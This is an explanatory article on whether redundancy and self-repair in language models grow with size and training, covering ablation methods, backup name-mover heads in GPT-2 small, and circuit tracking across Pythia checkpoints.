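# Do redundancy and self-repair in language models grow with model size and training time?

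## What redundancy and self-repair are, and how they are measured

Redundancy and self-repair let a trained neural network keep working after it loses a part. Researchers came across both in language models, which predict the next piece of a text from what came before, while studying how the models work inside. In a standard experiment, they switch off one small part and record how much worse the prediction gets. Quite often it gets only slightly worse, although the part had been contributing a good deal. Either other parts were already doing the same work (redundancy), or they change what they do once the part is gone (self-repair). Whether this tendency grows as models get larger and train for longer depends heavily on which of several quantities one measures.

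### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The residual stream starts as an embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do these computations. An attention head gives weights to positions in the text so far (it "attends" to them) and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An MLP layer handles each position separately and consists of hundreds or thousands of simple units called neurons. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to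 the residual stream, whether a whole layer, one head or one neuron.

After the last layer, a normalization step divides the vector by a number proportional to its length, and a matrix converts the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit compared with the rest, the higher the probability the model gives it as the next token.

Since every component adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum of component outputs, C₁ + C₂ + … . The logits are not quite a plain sum, because the divisor in the final normalization depends on all the components at once. But if one holds the divisor at the value it has on a given input, the remaining steps are linear, and the logit of the correct next token splits up in the same way:

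logit = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + b

Here w is the direction in the stream that raises the correct token's logit, and b is a constant. The term w·Cᵢ is the direct effect of component i, which includes only what the component itself writes toward the answer. A head can have a direct effect near zero and still be indispensable if a later head depends on its output.

### Ablation and the self-repair formula

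Experimenters find out what a component contributes by ablating it, which means running the model and replacing the component's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation with its output on an unrelated text.

The choice of ablation method affects the result. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) avoided zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* because they considered zero an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant, and removing it then does damage unrelated to the information the head was carrying. Zero ablation can also change the norm of the residual stream considerably, and therefore the divisor in the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda show that zero-ablating one head in the last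 attention layer of a small model can raise the correct logit even on tokens where the head had been pushing it up. Mean ablation avoids some of these problems, but its result depends on the reference texts, because averaging preserves whatever they have in common.

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair by comparing two changes that an ablation brings about:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

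Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, and a resample ablation reduces that effect to about zero. If nothing else in the network responded, the logit would fall by about 0.5. This is the deficit, meaning the direct effect that the intervention removes before anything responds. If the logit falls by only 0.2, that remaining loss is the output harm. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in direct effect, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has restored 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, of the deficit.

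The formula can also give negative values, whose meaning depends on the head's direct effect. If a head was pushing the correct token down, its direct effect is negative, and self-repair is negative when later components offset its removal. If the head was pushing the correct token up and the result is still negative, Rushing and Nanda call this breakage: later components do their own jobs worse because they relied on the head. Self-repair can also exceed the deficit, in which case the prediction improves after the ablation. When self-repair is expressed as a share of the deficit, a small deficit can produce extreme values. Because the definition starts from direct effects, it covers only heads that write to the output themselves and doesn't measure how well a network compensates for losing a head that works through other heads.

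### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case is GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 such sentences and found an average logit difference of 3.56, with the correct name having the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

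They then worked backwards from the output to find the circuit for the task, a small subgraph of the model's components and connections that reproduces the behaviour. The circuit contains 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. Two more heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. Researchers now call such heads copy-suppression heads.

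To check that they hadn't missed any copies, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name-movers at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then traced the output again in the ablated model, picked out the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the answer, and named them backup name-mover heads. Despite the name, only four looked much like ordinary name-movers. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

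Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation on 96 sentences and recorded each head's contribution to the logit difference. The table gives their figures. The line for everything else is calculated by subtraction.

| Source of the contribution | Intact model | Name-movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-mover heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
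| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The deficit is 2.52 and the output harm is 0.28, so the network restores close to 90% of what the ablation removes. The backup heads roughly triple their contribution but supply only about half of the repair. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, whose combined effect changes from opposing the right answer to favoring it. The two copy-suppression heads are in this group and may account for much of the change, because they suppress less when the prediction is weaker. Some of the rise in both groups may also reflect a difference in scale, because Gong and colleagues computed each column with the final normalization divisor from that run.

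To test whether the backup heads' response affects the model's output, Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers and held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which makes the response causally important. However, this drop is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen. Perhaps other components compensate when the backups are held fixed, or perhaps part of the 1.11 was rescaling.

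The backup heads also respond gradually, with no threshold at which they switch on. When Gong and colleagues turned the name-movers down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backup heads' output rose by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that work on self-repair has mostly looked for compensating parts after a deletion, when the opposition between parts already exists in the undamaged model. On the IOI task, every head that follows the paper's dose-response rule is a counterweight, a head that pushes against the others. On this view, much of the "repair" is these heads pushing back less when there is less to oppose. That would explain the swing in the 133 heads rather well. It fits the eight backup heads less easily, since as a group they favour the right answer before the ablation and favour it more afterwards.

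### Why one-at-a-time ablation misses backup heads

If a backup head does little in the intact model, how would anyone find it without already knowing which heads it backs up? Gong and colleagues show that in the extreme case nobody could, at least with the usual scores. Let q be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let the contribution to the answer be

q + (1 − q)·b

where b is 1 when the backup head is active and 0 when an experimenter ablates it. Imagine also an irrelevant head that appears nowhere in the formula. In the intact model q is 1, the expression equals 1 whatever b is, and ablating the backup changes nothing. Its gradient is zero as well, so tiny nudges to it change nothing either. The irrelevant head has exactly the same record, and any score that a researcher computes from one component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model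 must give both heads the same value. Now remove the main heads. With q at 0 the whole contribution is b, and ablating the backup destroys the answer while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

Their remedy, conditional co-ablation, follows directly from the example. One ablates each candidate head twice, once with the main heads in place and once with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows:

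score = size of effect without the main heads − size of effect with them

The size of an effect is the squared change in the logits, weighted by the probability that the intact model gives each token. Without the subtraction, a head that is important in both conditions would rank near the top. For GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 runs over the test sentences, about two for each of the 141 candidates.

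Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight known backup heads. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Ordinary single ablation reached 0.60, and the best of the standard intact-model scores reached 0.67. Measuring only in the damaged model gave 0.76, while comparing the intact and damaged models gave 0.94. The comparison gave similar results with mean ablation (0.97) and resample ablation (0.96). When they instead removed sets of three wrong heads, chosen to do a similar amount of damage at a similar depth, the probability fell to about 0.40.

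This test is partly circular. Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by knocking out the name-movers, which favors any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five dormant heads using only the intact model. On this list, their score reached 0.98 and single ablation reached 0.44. This partly addresses the problem, but heads qualified for the second list by contributing little in the intact model, so single ablation was almost certain to do poorly.

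Real backup heads are also easier to detect than the proof's imaginary one. They already contribute a combined 0.57 in the intact model. Checking which heads tend to be active together with the name-movers finds them almost as well, at 0.93, and checking which heads attend to the right name does slightly better, at 0.96, with no ablation. Both checks need some prior knowledge of the circuit. The common practice of scoring each head on its own, without considering how it relates to the circuit's main heads, fails to find them. A researcher who compares a small and a large model by ablating heads one at a time and counting the important ones will therefore miss backup heads in both, and will miss more in the model that has more of them.

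### Redundancy, self-repair and component swapping

A network is redundant for some behaviour if more than one component can support it, so that losing one has little effect on the behaviour. Self-repair occurs when the remaining components change what they contribute after one is lost, within the same forward pass (a single run of the model on a single text). The two often occur together, as in GPT-2 small, but either can occur alone.

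If two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and no other component matters, ablating one lowers the difference from 4 to 2, and the model still predicts the correct name. The heads are redundant, but self-repair is zero because the remaining head's output doesn't change. Self-repair can also occur without redundancy. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds some amount to a logit and a later one that cancels 70% of it. Ablating the first component also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 30% of that component's direct effect. By the formula, the network has repaired 70% of the damage, even though it has no component that could replace the first one.

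Component swapping happens during training, while the weights are changing and nobody is interfering, whereas self-repair happens in a finished model with fixed weights after an experimenter has interfered with it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed individual heads through the training of a 160-million-parameter model and saw one head act as a name-mover for a while and then abruptly stop. Late in training, another head lost its function just as a head in a higher layer took it up. Performance on the task stayed steady throughout. They call the supposed cause "load-balancing" and think it plausible that self-repair contributes, but leave the mechanism open. A network could have plenty of swapping and little self-repair, or the reverse, so evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

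### The Pythia models

Most of the evidence on size and training time comes from one family of models, *Pythia*. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained these transformers in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to study how models change with scale and over training. All sizes trained on the same public text, the Pile, in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. The group saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights, for each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step. They also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

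The architecture differs between sizes as follows. The total number of heads is layers times heads per layer.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Width of residual stream | Parameters without embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 512 | 19 million |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | 85 million |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 302 million |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 806 million |
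| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 2.5 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 5,120 | 11.3 billion |

The number of heads doesn't rise steadily with the number of parameters. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same layout but differ in width, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. The 1B model has fewer heads than the 160M model and a third as many as the 410M model, and each of its heads is four times as wide as theirs. If spare capacity depends on having many separate heads rather than on the number of parameters, the 1B model should depart from the trend across model sizes.

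Pythia's design also limits which components can respond to an ablation. In each layer, the attention heads and the MLP read the same input in parallel, so ablating a head cannot change the output of the MLP in the same layer. If the ablated head is in the last layer, only the final normalization can respond.

The suite is well controlled but has three limitations. Biderman and colleagues used lower learning rates for larger models, and the largest model's rate was a little over a tenth of the smallest's. Every model also read the same amount of text, so the 70M model saw about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model about 25. A difference between the smallest and largest models might therefore come from size or from how thoroughly each was trained. Finally, the original suite has only one training run for each size and dataset, so an odd result at one size may be due to chance. *PolyPythias*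 (2025) adds 45 runs, for a total of ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, and reports that training is largely stable from run to run, with some exceptions.

### What "increase" could refer to

A claim that redundancy or self-repair increases with size could mean that larger models have more parts able to do the same job. This meaning is closest to the everyday sense of redundancy. Such parts are hard to count, because a part's ability may be visible only when the parts that normally do the job are removed.

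A claim that redundancy grows could mean that circuits get larger, but a larger circuit need not contain any spare components. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance, and they find that larger models tend to need larger circuits. If the extra heads extend a chain in which each head depends on the one before it, the larger circuit has more places where it can break. The search also scores connections in the intact model, so it would miss a fully dormant backup.

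A third quantity, the one the self-repair formula leads to, is the share of damage restored. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) inflicts comparable damage on models of several sizes and measures how much of it each one offsets. The share can fall while the amount of repair rises. For example, a small model might lose 2 units of direct effect and restore 1.6, while a large one loses 4 and restores 2.4. The large model does more repair, possibly with many more heads taking part, but it restores only 60% of its loss, compared with 80% for the small model. Its output harm is therefore four times as large, at 1.6 units compared with 0.4.

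Finally, the claim could be about how much damage the whole network can tolerate, measured by how many weights one can delete, or how coarsely one can round them, before performance suffers. This measure requires no knowledge of circuits and matters to anyone who wants to compress a model, but it is the least related to self-repair. A network with thousands of weights that do nothing would tolerate heavy deletion without repairing anything. Conversely, a network that repairs the loss of three heads almost perfectly might still fail when every layer is slightly damaged at once, because the parts that would do the repairing are damaged too.

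## Four task circuits followed through Pythia's training: same algorithm, different heads

The idea that a circuit keeps its algorithm while its heads change comes mainly from one study, in which Tigges and colleagues followed four tasks through Pythia's training. They also found that larger models have larger circuits, and that these circuits change less from checkpoint to checkpoint. Together, these findings are only weak evidence that larger models have more backup capacity, because the study didn't measure self-repair and most of its results have other explanations.

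### The tasks and the search for circuits

The tasks are simple enough for fairly small models, and earlier work had already studied how other models solve them.

| Task | Example | Preferred continuation | Measure | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "… John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | Logit difference | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | Logit difference | 70 |
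| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or later | Probability difference | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | Probability difference | 200 |

Each prompt has a corrupted version that shifts the model toward a different answer. In the IOI version, "Mary" replaces the second "John", so the right answer becomes "John". In the agreement version, "key" replaces "keys". In the greater-than version, the starting year ends in 01, which shifts the model toward years that are too early for the original prompt.

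Tigges and colleagues tested behaviour in models up to 12B, but they searched for circuits only from 70M to 2.8B, at each of the 154 checkpoints. Corrupting every connection between components separately would have taken far too many runs. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the importance of all connections at once:

score ≈ (corrupted activation − normal activation) × average gradient

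A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, but swapping in a corrupted activation is usually a larger one. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several steps between the normal prompt and its corrupted version. It needs the same number of passes through the model however many connections the model has.

They then kept the connections with the largest scores, positive or negative, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance while everything outside it carried corrupted activations. A circuit that meets this rule is enough for the task. Testing for redundancy would instead require removing the circuit and measuring how well the rest of the model performs.

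### The circuits form early

Models of different sizes learn the tasks after training on similar amounts of text. Most of them develop induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. (An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it.) Greater-than performance appears right afterwards. Name-mover heads emerge between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance.

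Larger models learn faster only up to a point. The models from 410M to 2.8B learn IOI fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models have learning curves more like that of the 160M model. All models except the 70M model end training with about the same performance.

Eight billion tokens is less than 3% of Pythia's training, so performance on these tasks is roughly flat for nearly all of the run. Any later changes to the circuits happen after the model has learned the tasks.

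### Testing whether the algorithm stays the same

The algorithm test covers only the IOI task. Tigges and colleagues first worked out the circuit in the fully trained 160M model and found mostly the same steps as in GPT-2 small. Induction heads detect the repeated name. In larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, help them do this. S-inhibition heads then steer the name-mover heads, which write the answer together with the copy-suppression heads.

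To measure how much one head matters to another, they used path patching. Take one S-inhibition head as the sender and the name-movers as receivers:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and record every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered run, and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record what the name-movers would now compute.
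3. Run the original prompt once more, give the name-movers those recorded values, and see how much the logit difference changes.

Freezing the other heads isolates the route from sender to receiver, because the change could otherwise also reach the name-movers through them.

For each step of the algorithm, they then calculated how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected types:

ratio = total absolute effect of heads of the expected type / total absolute effect of all heads

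| Step | Expected heads | Effect measured on | Ratio after the circuit has formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | Name-movers and copy-suppression heads | The output | Above 70% |
| Steering attention | S-inhibition heads | The name-movers | Generally above 50% |
| Detecting the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | The S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

They calculated the ratios at every checkpoint of the 160M model after its circuit formed, and at about a third of the available checkpoints for larger models up to 2.8B. None of the ratios shifted sharply, even when individual heads changed roles.

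This is good evidence that the roles persist, but the ratios would look the same under very different amounts of redundancy, because Tigges and colleagues chose the qualifying heads afresh at each checkpoint. Suppose one name-mover has an effect of 3 and all unrecognised heads together have an effect of 1. The ratio is 3/4, or 75%. It stays at 75% if another name-mover replaces the first, if two name-movers contribute 1.5 each, or if every effect in the model halves. The formula also uses absolute values, so a head that pushes against the right answer counts as much as one that supports it.

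The criteria for counting a head were also fairly loose. A name-mover had to score above 10% on a test of copying, and ablating it had to lower the logit difference. An induction or duplicate-token head needed only an above-average score on its test. Checking for an effect on the output is important because a head can have the right attention pattern without contributing to the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studies this problem using the IOI head types in Pythia 1B and two OLMo models. Its results are hard to compare with the earlier ones, though. It reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, so the prompts or the scoring must differ considerably.

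Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia mostly push down the wrong name, which helps with the task. Those in GPT-2 small push down the correct name, so they can compensate for an ablation by doing this less. Pythia's heads can't compensate this way, so the nearly 90% recovery in GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to Pythia's recovery on the same sentences.

### Heads that lose their function

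In the 160M model, Tigges and colleagues followed up to five heads of each type. Head (4,6), head 6 in layer 4 counting from zero, became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion.

The other case involves successor heads, which support the greater-than task by raising the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" or "12" after "11". Head (5,9) was the main successor head for most of training. It lost this function toward the end, as head (11,0), in the model's last layer, became a stronger successor head. Performance on the greater-than task stayed stable.

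These changes may have been less abrupt than they appear, because neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart for most of the run. A handover between heads that took several hundred steps would look like a jump.

The way they scored the heads says more about what happened. For successor heads, they used a matrix M:

M = (output matrix) × (head's copying matrix) × (first MLP applied to the embeddings)

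The entry M[x][y] is the amount by which the head would raise word y if it attended fully to word x. The test words were numbers, weekdays and months. The successor score is the share of pairs for which the correct next item gets the highest value of any test item. The name-mover score is the share of names whose logits are among the five highest when the head processes them as if it attended fully to them.

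Neither score depends on what other heads do during a run, and the successor score depends only on the model's weights. The weights must therefore have changed when the score of (11,0) rose. Self-repair happens with the weights fixed, so the rise cannot be self-repair, although self-repair might still have protected performance while the weights were changing.

The scores also don't measure how much a head contributes. A high copying score means the head would copy a name if it attended to one. Perhaps (4,6) was contributing little when it stopped, and the other name-movers were already contributing most of the effect. Its decline could then have been harmless without any other head compensating for it.

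The total successor score is also hard to reconcile with a simple transfer of the function from one head to another. When Tigges and colleagues added up the scores of all heads in each circuit, the total eventually fell while performance did not. They suggest that fewer heads may have been doing the job, each with a larger effect on the output. If so, (11,0) wasn't simply replacing what (5,9) had lost. The three ratios cover only IOI, so it is still unclear whether the greater-than algorithm stayed the same as the heads changed.

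### Does a swap need a reserve?

The conjecture that self-repair contributes to this "load-balancing" is reasonable, but ordinary training could produce the same record without any reserve at all.

Suppose two heads, A and B, together add 3 to the logit difference. At four successive checkpoints their contributions are:

| Checkpoint | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
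| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Performance never changes, but if neither head responds to the other during a forward pass, ablating A at the first checkpoint removes the full 3, because B has learned nothing yet. Gradient descent alone can keep the total steady. If A weakens slightly, the loss rises slightly, and the next updates strengthen whatever reduces it. This compensation is spread over many updates, and the model could not at any point have made up for a sudden loss of A.

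If there is a reserve, B could already contribute at the first checkpoint if A were removed. Removing A would then barely reduce performance, so training would put little pressure on A to keep its function, and A could gradually change to do something else. The two accounts predict the same flat performance curve but different results from ablating A before the swap.

The test is therefore to ablate (5,9) on greater-than prompts at a checkpoint shortly before it fades, and see whether the contribution of (11,0) rises in the same forward pass. The result should be compared with the same measurement from a period when no swap was coming. If heads tend to lose their functions when other heads can already perform them, self-repair should be higher before swaps. Without such a test, the swaps are evidence that training can move a function between heads, but weak evidence about whether a finished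 model can still perform the task when one of those heads is removed.

Later work suggests that it is fairly ordinary for functions to move between heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also finds that the leading heads in Pythia's agreement circuit often change after performance has settled. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares separately initialised training runs of the same architectures. Heads in the middle layers differed most between runs, and more so in deeper models, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. If the heads that perform a function differ this much between runs, it is less surprising that they can also change within one.

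They also found that weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, made heads considerably more consistent across runs. Which heads perform which functions therefore depends partly on training settings, and how much they swap functions may too.

By contrast, the timing of head formation seems consistent across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every random seed of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. No one seems to have repeated the three-ratio test through the training of another model family, so the claim about a stable algorithm rests on one task in one family.

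### Circuit overlap over training

To see how much whole circuits change, Tigges and colleagues used Jaccard similarity:

similarity = components in both circuits / components in either circuit

The circuit at each checkpoint was compared with earlier ones and scored for similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The scores were then smoothed by giving recent values more weight. Larger models tended to have higher similarity and fewer sharp fluctuations, while the 70M and 160M models were the most volatile. The gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

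Part of the steadiness may come from circuit size. Replacing one component in a circuit of 10 leaves 9 shared out of the 11 that appear in at least one version, a similarity of 0.82. Replacing one in a circuit of 50 gives 49/51, or 0.96. A similar number of replacements would therefore make the larger circuit look steadier. If the same proportion of components changed in both, their average similarities would be close, but the smaller circuit's score would still fluctuate more. Separating these effects would require the number of components that changed as well as the similarity.

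Tigges and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's circuit with the final one. Similarity drifted upward, though components entered and left at every checkpoint. When they weighted connections by their scores, similarity changed much more smoothly. This suggests that many of the changes involved weak connections close to the cutoff, where a tiny change in score determines whether a component is in the circuit.

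Circuit search adds noise even when the model doesn't change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept the models fixed, resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The average similarity between the resulting circuits was only 0.56. Similarity was lower for the larger Llama-3.2 1B than for GPT-2 small, the opposite of the size pattern in Pythia.

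Their figure makes it risky to treat each change in a circuit as a change in the model, but it can't simply be subtracted from the Pythia results as a noise floor. It measures overlap in connections, while the Pythia curves measure overlap in components. Some of their circuits also had only a handful of connections, and using the same prompts at every checkpoint would remove much of this noise. Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested a revised version of EAP-IG on four models, including Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and found that its circuits were at least as consistent as the original's, and often more so.

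Even a real difference between two circuits may not affect what they compute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the words were and repeated each search three times with fresh samples. The circuits contained different connections, but a core of connections shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model larger than 70M parameters. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common words.

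They attribute this partly to redundant routes. When several connections can do the same job, small differences can change which ones the search keeps. This is closer to evidence of redundancy than the head swaps are, because the alternative routes exist in the same finished model. A drop in the overlap curves between checkpoints could therefore mean either that a function has moved within the model or that the search has picked another of several routes that were there all along. The copying and successor scores of individual heads are less affected by this problem, since each depends on a head and a few surrounding weights rather than on which circuit the search selects.

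### Do larger models have more redundant circuits?

Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components in each circuit over all checkpoints and compared the averages with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for IOI and agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They take this to mean that larger models have more heads of the same kind doing the same job. If they are right, larger models have at least one ingredient of redundancy.

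The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than result does. All four are positive, which is some evidence of a trend, but they come from the same six models. For IOI, the smallest circuit belongs to the 70M model, which Tigges and colleagues left out of the algorithm test because it doesn't learn the task. That also makes its circuit a poor endpoint for a trend.

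A more serious problem is that larger models have more heads. Across these six Pythia sizes, the number of parameters and the number of heads have a correlation of about 0.9. If every circuit used exactly 10% of its model's heads, so that larger models spread the task no more widely, circuit size would still correlate with model size as strongly as it does for greater-than. The search also began with an upper limit of 5% of all connections, which allows much larger circuits in larger models.

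So the useful number is the circuit's share of the model, which Bayat Makou and colleagues report for the copying task. They used a different search method, which removes connections one by one as long as each removal changes the output by less than a threshold. The table's connection counts are calculated from their percentages. The last column shows how far each circuit's output is from the full model's, with zero being a perfect match.

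| Model | Heads | Possible connections | Share in circuit | Connections in circuit | Departure from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 | 0.29 |
| 1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 | 0.50 |

The share falls steeply as the number of possible connections grows, but that would happen even if each head kept the same number of important connections, because the number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of heads. The number of circuit connections per head in the model is a fairer measure. It stays between 9 and 10 in the three smallest models, whose circuits match the full model about equally well, so their circuits grow almost exactly in proportion to the number of heads.

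The 1B model is an exception. It has more parameters than the 410M model but a third as many heads, and its circuit has about a quarter as many connections. Its circuit also matches the full model less closely, and a looser match takes fewer connections. The 1.4B model is a better comparison because its circuit matches the full model about as closely as the 1B circuit does. It has three times as many heads as the 1B model, and its circuit is more than twice as large. On this task, circuit size seems to depend more on the number of heads than on the number of parameters.

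The 410M and 1.4B models would be ideal for testing width because they have the same layout, but these figures don't show whether width has any effect. The wider model has the smaller circuit, but it also has the worse match. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that moving to the next threshold up or down changes circuit size by a factor of two to three, which is more than the difference between these two models.

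*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, identifying who performs the action in a sentence. The experiment zero-ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer separately in six models, from 0.4 million to 355 million parameters. The number of layers needed to account for 80% of the total effect rose from 2.3 to 21.3, while their share of all layers fell from 58% to 44%. The two largest models were versions of GPT-2 and the other four were custom models, so size wasn't the only difference. Still, whether the effect looks more or less spread out in the larger models depends on whether one reports the count or the share.

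Circuit size didn't rise steadily with training time. Tigges and colleagues found that it sometimes stayed stable and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern by task or model. If longer training steadily added redundant components to these circuits, the increase didn't show up in their measured size.

A large circuit may also contain parts that serve different prompts. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each agreement prompt in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits fell into two groups by prompt wording, with almost no overlap between them. They saw the same dependence on wording in Pythia-160M. For the IOI task, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) finds that Pythia's circuits vary mainly with surface wording, while GPT-2's vary with the order of the names. A circuit averaged over many prompts can thus combine several routes,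 each used for a different kind of sentence. Wu and colleagues call these redundant algorithms. They are redundant in that one general route could have replaced them all, but a head that handles one wording may not compensate for losing the head that handles another.

Circuit counts can also be too low, because scores from the intact model can miss dormant backups. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and Yang (2025) use logic gates to describe the general problem. In an OR gate, either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Corrupting one changes nothing as long as the other works, so a standard search often finds only part of the gate. Chen and Yang also run the reverse experiment, which starts from a corrupted run and restores one component at a time. Restoring either input brings the output back, so the search can find both.

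This works for two heads that are both active in the normal run. It would still miss a fully dormant backup, because the experimenter restores the activation from the normal run, when the backup was contributing nothing.

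## A subject-verb agreement circuit that shrinks during training

The number of attention heads and MLP layers in a circuit can stay steady while the number of neurons it uses within them changes a great deal, so Yao, Boguraev, Pimentel and Mahowald counted neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, they tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M. In most runs, the set of neurons needed to control agreement shrank by more than 90% after the model had learned the task.

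Removing the main neurons for agreement mostly did more damage to these models as training went on, whereas it should have done less if they were building up spare capacity. This is only indirect evidence against growing redundancy, because Yao and colleagues didn't measure self-repair.

### Measuring the size of the circuit

The test sentences put a distracting phrase between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", which should continue with a singular verb such as "is". Each sentence has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject ("The guards near the doctors"). The agreement gap compares the two verbs:

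gap = log (probability of the verb that fits the first sentence / probability of the verb that fits its partner)

A model that handles both sentences correctly has a positive gap on the first and a negative gap on the partner. Two further measures describe how much a set of neurons matters:

necessity = (gap − gap after mean ablation) / gap

sufficiency = (gap − gap after swap) / (gap − gap on the partner)

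In a swap, the model runs on the first sentence, but the chosen neurons take their activations from the partner sentence. Suppose the gap is +3.5 on the first sentence and −3.5 on the partner. If ablating a set of neurons lowers the gap to 1.4, the set is 60% necessary. If swapping their activations lowers it to 0, the set is 50% sufficient, because the gap has moved halfway to its value on the partner sentence.

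Yao and colleagues ranked all MLP neurons at the subject's position using relevance patching (RelP). RelP freezes the model's nonlinear parts at their values for the sentence, then multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the gap with respect to that activation. They defined k₅₀ as the smallest k for which the top k neurons are at least 50% necessary and at least 50% sufficient. An exact search would have taken too much computation, so they tested only powers of two and interpolated. A k₅₀ of 21 is therefore an estimate between 16 and 32.

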